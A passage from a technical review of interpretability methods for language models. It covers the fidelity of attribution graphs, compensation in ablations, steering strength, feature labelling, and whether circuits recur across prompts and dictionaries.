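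One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Agreement was much worse in later layers, especially in the size of the differences. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful by this measure. A short route is therefore more trustworthy than a long one, even when both have high attributions.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten routes, but they can do so by leaving out steps that the original model performs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapsed these into features in layer 1. It also left out a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model contains that chain, the cross-layer graph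 is easier to read but shows the wrong mechanism.

### Compensation

An ablation can show no effect even when the route is real, because other features may compensate. Suppose the worked example had a backup feature E in layer 2, with encoder vector (−1, 0), bias 3 and decoder vector (0, 1.5). On the original prompt, the stream it reads is (3.5, 0.5), so its pre-activation is −0.5 and E is inactive. Halving A changes the stream to (2, 0.5) and raises E to 1. E then adds 3 to the target, which cancels the loss from A and B, so the target stays at 3.5 and A appears to have no effect.

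Ameisen and colleagues mention this kind of self-correction by previously inactive components as one reason an ablation may not match the graph. To check for it, a researcher can list the features that become active only in the changed run, then repeat the test while holding them at zero. In the example, the target would fall to 0.5. This would show that A normally supports the target and that other features can compensate when A is removed.

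Several active features may also have the same effect from the start. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features promote that word in particular contexts. Suppressing only one such feature may do little, so they usually suppress features in groups. The result for a group doesn't show how much each feature contributes.

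### How strongly to steer

In many tests, setting features to zero isn't enough to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues often had to multiply features by negative numbers, or activate a new feature well above its usual level. On the acronym prompt, multiplying the single feature for saying "A" as the second letter by −1 had only a minor effect on "DAG", while multiplying it by −5 had a clear one. They suspect that larger changes are needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

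The risk is that strong steering takes the model outside its normal range, where a change in the output may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text. An experiment with an Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives an idea of the scale. The feature began to affect answers clearly when the added vector was about half as long as the layer's typical activation vector:

$$\lVert \alpha v \rVert \approx 0.5\,\lVert x \rVert$$

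Here $v$ is the feature's direction, $\alpha$ the steering strength and $x$ a typical activation vector. Much weaker steering did almost nothing, and much stronger steering produced repetitive gibberish. Even at the best strength, the answers scored about 0.75 out of 2 for mentioning the tower and 1 out of 2 for fluency.

The useful range also depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business didn't clearly change. At 11, it mentioned the tower in its business ideas but answered "Who are you?" with gibberish. The Golden Gate experiment used ten times the feature's highest observed activation, which here would be a strength of about 48, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The length of the layer's activations therefore seems a better starting point for choosing a strength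 than the feature's maximum, though the one-half figure comes from a single feature in a small model.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found similar problems with SAE features from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little influence. This may be partly because activation vectors get longer with depth in this family of models, so steering at a given strength disturbs the activations much more near the input.

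Small changes in steering strength could have odd effects. The unsteered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. Steering with a feature for the effects of coffee on health changed the answer to coffee at strength 5. At 6 the answer was hot tea, with coffee mentioned only afterwards, and at 8 the syntax began to break down. A tennis feature changed the model's answer for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. Other features had no visible effect below strength 10.

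These examples come from short continuations with a fixed random seed, so some of the unexpected outputs may be due to chance. Even a small disturbance could make the model switch from one likely sport to another. Repeating each test with several seeds, and with random directions of the same size, would show whether the soccer output was related to the tennis feature. Ronge and colleagues present their cases as illustrations rather than a representative sample, but argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for safety-critical uses.

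They also found that a test can appear to confirm a wrong label. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". Someone who had tested it only on sentences about coffee would probably have accepted the label.

The result of a suppression test also depends on the prompt. For example, one feature in layer 18 is labelled as referring to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee". It is active after "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word is "poison", but inactive on the word "coffee" alone. Suppressing it might therefore confirm a route in "We drank coffee" but have no effect in another sentence about coffee. To find out how far a route generalises, a researcher has to repeat the test on prompts that vary the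 wording and the subject separately.

Tests on an internal target can avoid some of the problems of strong steering, because the text doesn't have to change. The researcher can reduce an upstream feature by 10%, then 20%, and see whether the target falls in proportion. Changes this small are less likely to activate backup features or make the model's output incoherent. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is weak evidence that the route operates on the original prompt.

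## Whether a feature's causes explain the model's behaviour

A trace can pass these tests and still fail to explain what the model did. Suppose a researcher traces a toxicity feature back to a slur quoted in a harassment report and concludes that the model wrote "removed" because it recognised the slur. That conclusion depends on the first three claims below. A general statement about how the model handles toxic quotations also depends on the fourth.

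1. The feature's label is right.
2. The route in the diagram caused the feature's activity.
3. The feature affected the output.
4. The same route operates on other prompts.

### Whether the label is right

A feature labelled as a concept may respond to a stock phrase instead, as the supposed reasoning features did. Labels can also change with the researcher's question. Palit and colleagues describe one feature in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B as responding to expletives and slurs when they discuss toxicity, but as a marker of film-review style when they discuss sentiment. The feature appeared on 87 of 100 sentiment prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative reviews. They also call a layer 9 feature a truth detector for newswire-style claims, but a caption in their paper links it to city names. One of their three sets of true and false statements was about cities, so a feature for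 city names could help predict truth on that data without representing truth.

A trace can also correct a label. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, returned to a circuit that Marks and colleagues had found in Pythia-70M. The circuit predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. It included a feature for succession, the step from one item in an ordered list to the next, but this feature had no inputs in the circuit. The original method kept only features that changed the output, so it left out features that mattered only for activating the succession feature.

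Mueller used the same method with the succession feature as the target. In the new graph, features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. A second chain started from features for commas. The trace supported the succession label but suggested that the feature responds mainly to numbers. A researcher could check this with letters or days of the week. The graph also contained features for a citation format that was common in the sample texts, and these may reflect the sample more than succession.

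### Whether the route caused the activity

Frozen attention, error nodes and the limited fidelity of replacement models all weaken the claim that a feature's causes explain the model's behaviour. The claim also has a logical problem. A route is a chain of causes, and Mueller points out that the last event in a chain doesn't always depend on the first. In a standard example from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it.

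Similarly, in the earlier example with the backup feature E, B depends on A and the target depends on B, but halving A leaves the target unchanged.

Dependence is certain to carry through an intermediate feature if two conditions hold:

- Every path from the source to the target goes through the intermediate feature.
- Changing the source can give the intermediate feature any value it is able to take.

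Features in a language model rarely meet either condition. Many upstream features influence each one, and the number of paths around it grows exponentially with the distance between layers. The entire residual stream at the end of a layer would be a suitable bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret. Mueller therefore recommends assuming that dependence does not carry through unless there is evidence that it does.

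This objection affects predictions made from a route more than the attribution itself, because the contributions still add up on the original prompt. To claim that the target would have been lower without the first feature in a route, a researcher has to change that feature and measure the target, not just confirm each link separately.

### Whether the feature affected the output

A feature can be strongly active and have well-tested causes, yet not influence the next word. The clearest evidence comes from the Concept-Targeted Attribution experiments by Palit and colleagues, which compared what causes a concept's representation with what causes the output on the same prompts.

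To find a direction for each concept, they took 5,000 texts with it and 5,000 without it, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The direction $w$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, and the probe's score is the dot product of $w$ with the residual stream $x$:

$$w = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert}, \qquad S = w \cdot x$$

For each concept, they then chose the layer where the average score rises most steeply on texts with the concept. They didn't simply choose the layer with the most accurate probe, because the residual stream carries information forward, so that layer may not be the one that computes the concept. The backward calculation is the same as for a feature, with $w$ in place of the encoder vector.

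They removed the features found in only one of the two graphs and also tested those found in both. The table gives the average probe score for Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

| Concept | No removal | Probe-only removed | Output-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
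| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing the probe-only features never changed the next token, so many of the toxicity score's causes do not explain the model's choice of that token. The shared features are better candidates for explaining both the score and the token, since removing them lowered the score and changed the next token on 38% of prompts.

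The results for the other concepts are less clear. Most of the truthfulness score depended on shared features, which made it harder to separate the model's representation of truth from its choice of words. The reasoning score was negative on every test prompt, so the probe was not detecting reasoning on those prompts.

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing probe-only features never changed the next token and removing output-only features always did, for all four concepts. But the scores behaved less consistently:

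- The truthfulness score was 0.11 both before and after the removal of the probe-only features. The probe was in layer 1 and only 55.2% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, and there were only about 11 features to remove. This result is therefore almost no evidence either way.
- The sentiment score went from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a rise towards zero, but it went far beyond zero.
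- Removing the shared features raised the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67, although these features were supposed to support it.

Palit and colleagues also don't report removing equally large groups of random features, which would be an important control. The "control" in their tables is the model with nothing removed. In Gemma, the output-only groups were 1.8 to 4.1 times as large as the probe-only groups, with about 347 features against 190 for toxicity. Removing the same numbers of other active features might have had the same effects on the next token.

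Some of the separation may also be automatic, because removing features that feed directly into the probe is bound to lower its score, while output-only features in layers after the probe cannot affect that score. Nearly all of Llama's layers come after its truthfulness probe, which is in layer 1. The test with 50 prompts per concept also counted only changes in the most likely next token. A toxicity representation could make other words more likely, or affect a later sentence, without changing that token.

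### What a random control can miss

Even a comparison with a random control would not show that a feature's content matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons met the usual standard.

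Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they had taken on other capital questions, and the preference barely changed. The activations were nearly constant. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically deviated by 0.12 between questions. The model depended on this steady signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about a particular city.

A researcher could run the same check on a toxicity trace by giving the toxicity features the values they have when the report quotes a harmless message, instead of setting them to zero. If the next word changes, the content of the features probably matters. To claim that the slur caused the word through those features, the researcher also has to show that changing the upstream features affects the word, because they may affect the toxicity features without affecting the word, even if the toxicity features do affect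 it.

A feature that doesn't affect the next word can still be worth tracing. Mueller suggests keeping such features when the aim is to understand how a model will behave on new inputs, and leaving them out when the aim is only to edit or shrink the model.

### Whether the route operates on other prompts

Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to "execution traces", which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. A researcher has to compare many prompts to make that general claim.

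The evidence suggests that routes often recur when a prompt is reworded but change with its structure. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what made attention heads attend where they did when a model had to supply the right one of two names. Each prompt had its own circuit, a small set of components and connections behind the behaviour, and these circuits formed clear groups. In GPT-2, the groups depended heavily on the order of the names, while in a small Pythia model they depended on finer differences in wording. The same head could receive different signals in different groups. When Franco and colleagues translated the task, the model reused many components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

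Other studies find families of circuits within a task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), GPT-2's circuits for prompts with two people and prompts with three people fell into separate clusters, although other clusters combined several variants of a task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) compared 64 arithmetic subtasks that differed in the lengths of their numbers. It found about five families when circuits needed a correlation of 0.6 to count as equivalent, but only one at 0.4. Whether two prompts use the same circuit therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen.

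There is also evidence of shared components. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that, on average, 73% of the attention heads it associated with a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples. Palit and colleagues report that the features most useful for predicting a probe's score appeared in its graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, even though the rest of the graphs varied. This comparison favours recurring features, because a feature that rarely appears can't be very useful for prediction.

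The choice of example prompts affects which circuit is found, even for one task and one model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B from two random samples of examples. The overlap in connections, on the measure CircuitLens uses to compare texts, was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). But the steering vectors built from the circuits were almost the same, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Averaging many decoder vectors hides differences between individual connections, so successful steering is weak evidence that a particular circuit is correct.

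### Separately trained dictionaries

Training a new dictionary can also change a route, even when the model and the prompt stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For one part of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

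If each feature had an independent 30% chance of reappearing after retraining, all three upstream features in a route would reappear less than 3% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because the features that matter most seem to be the most stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated each SAE feature's chance of reappearing in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

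Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can divide the same underlying space in different ways. Suppose one dictionary describes a contribution to the residual stream as a single feature that writes (2, 2), while another uses two features that write (2, 0) and (0, 2). For a target with encoder vector (1, 2), the first diagram has one edge of 6 and the second has edges of 2 and 4. Both diagrams total 6, although they contain different features. Comparing the combined contribution of related features may therefore be more useful than matching them one by one.

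Changing how SAEs are trained can also reduce this instability. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of it to letting encoder and decoder vectors vary separately, and reports that aligning them makes independently trained SAEs more alike. It measures agreement by averaging the similarity between each decoder vector in one SAE and its closest match in the other.

These results all concern individual features or groups of them. There seems to be no published test of whether whole routes reappear across separately trained transcoders. A probe would be a convenient target for such a test because its direction does not come from a dictionary and would stay the same when the transcoders changed.

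### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may explain the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for the task with two names, they searched for another and penalised the search for reusing connections from the first:

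$$L_{overlap} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections, $R$ is the set of connections in the first circuit, and $\sigma(l_e)$ measures how strongly the new search favours keeping connection $e$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit solved the task every time with all other connections set to zero.

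Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, but their results leave room for doubt. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although this took out just 96 of the second circuit's connections. Those connections may have been essential, or the rest of the model may have interfered. In either case, the full model does not necessarily rely on a circuit that works by itself.

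Yavuz found that a single group of neurons can favour different answers, depending on its activations. The experiment used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each chain of facts, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values when the model was asked only the first step (in this example, naming the country). Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France") to the final one ("Paris") in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

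Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A single neuron was enough to change some answers, while others needed up to eight. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. The groups had similar effects on rephrased questions but much weaker ones on other chains. Values from an unrelated chain also substantially reduced the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

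If different circuits perform the same computation, the choice between them may matter little. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

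Makou and colleagues also trained small models to use different components for two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. The tests are therefore less likely to have missed real specialisation in Pythia. They did not test features inside components, so a single shared connection could still contain several different feature routes.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analysis instead of the input and got a less reassuring result. Mahale ran one library on GPT-2 Small with many combinations of published settings, such as how to remove a component and how to measure success. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement was that early layers were responsible for the behaviour, and the second most common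 was that late layers were.

Using the same measure of success throughout lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers were responsible, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method therefore finds real information, but two analysts using it can't count on reaching the same conclusion. These circuits were also not interchangeable in function, whereas those of Makou and colleagues seemed to be. The two studies used different tasks, and Mahale tested only one model.

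A backward trace from a feature avoids some of this ambiguity. Once the prompt, dictionary and frozen values are fixed, each direct contribution has exactly one value, and the method involves no search that could produce a different answer. The choice of dictionary and the pruning still introduce ambiguity. Researchers can reduce it by repeating the trace with other transcoders and pruning thresholds, and reporting only the routes that persist.

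### Traces and simpler methods

A trace may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues credit purely behavioural experiments with discoveries such as in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Such experiments also showed that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. A linear probe is another simple option when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

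Palit and colleagues' results show how much a list of features can leave out. Their sentiment probe for Gemma-2-2B was 80.1% accurate at the layer they traced, but the presence or absence of the 100 most active features explained only about 8% of the variation in the probe's score there. The same approach worked much better for toxicity, where the predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.86. A list that also recorded each feature's strength would probably do better. Still, for deciding whether a review is positive, the probe is simpler and more informative than the list.

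The researchers also used the shape of the graphs to predict how accurate each probe was, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is evidence that accurate probes have more concentrated causes. But it is a roundabout way to measure accuracy, because they had to train the prediction model on probes whose accuracy they already knew, and they built about 10,400 graphs for Gemma. Testing a probe on new labelled texts takes very little computation.

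A circuit diagram small enough to read may also be a poor basis for predicting what the full model will do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the feature circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit recovered the full model's performance.

Tracing is useful because it can suggest explanations nobody had thought to test. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Gemma-2-2B names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses a route through features for Texas and also shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Both routes lead to "Austin", so nobody could tell from the answer alone that the model used both.

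Such a finding is useful if it leads to a prediction that could fail. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Hanna and Ameisen's planning study in this way. A planning feature must represent the coming word before the model writes it, and changing the feature must affect what the model writes. These predictions failed, at least in part, for Spanish articles and rhyming couplets, which makes the successes with "an" more informative.

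Lindsey and colleagues also recommend using graphs to generate hypotheses and interventions or probes to test them. They leave open which applications need the detail that a graph provides. One way to find out would be to train models with hidden knowledge or goals and measure how long researchers with different tools take to discover them.
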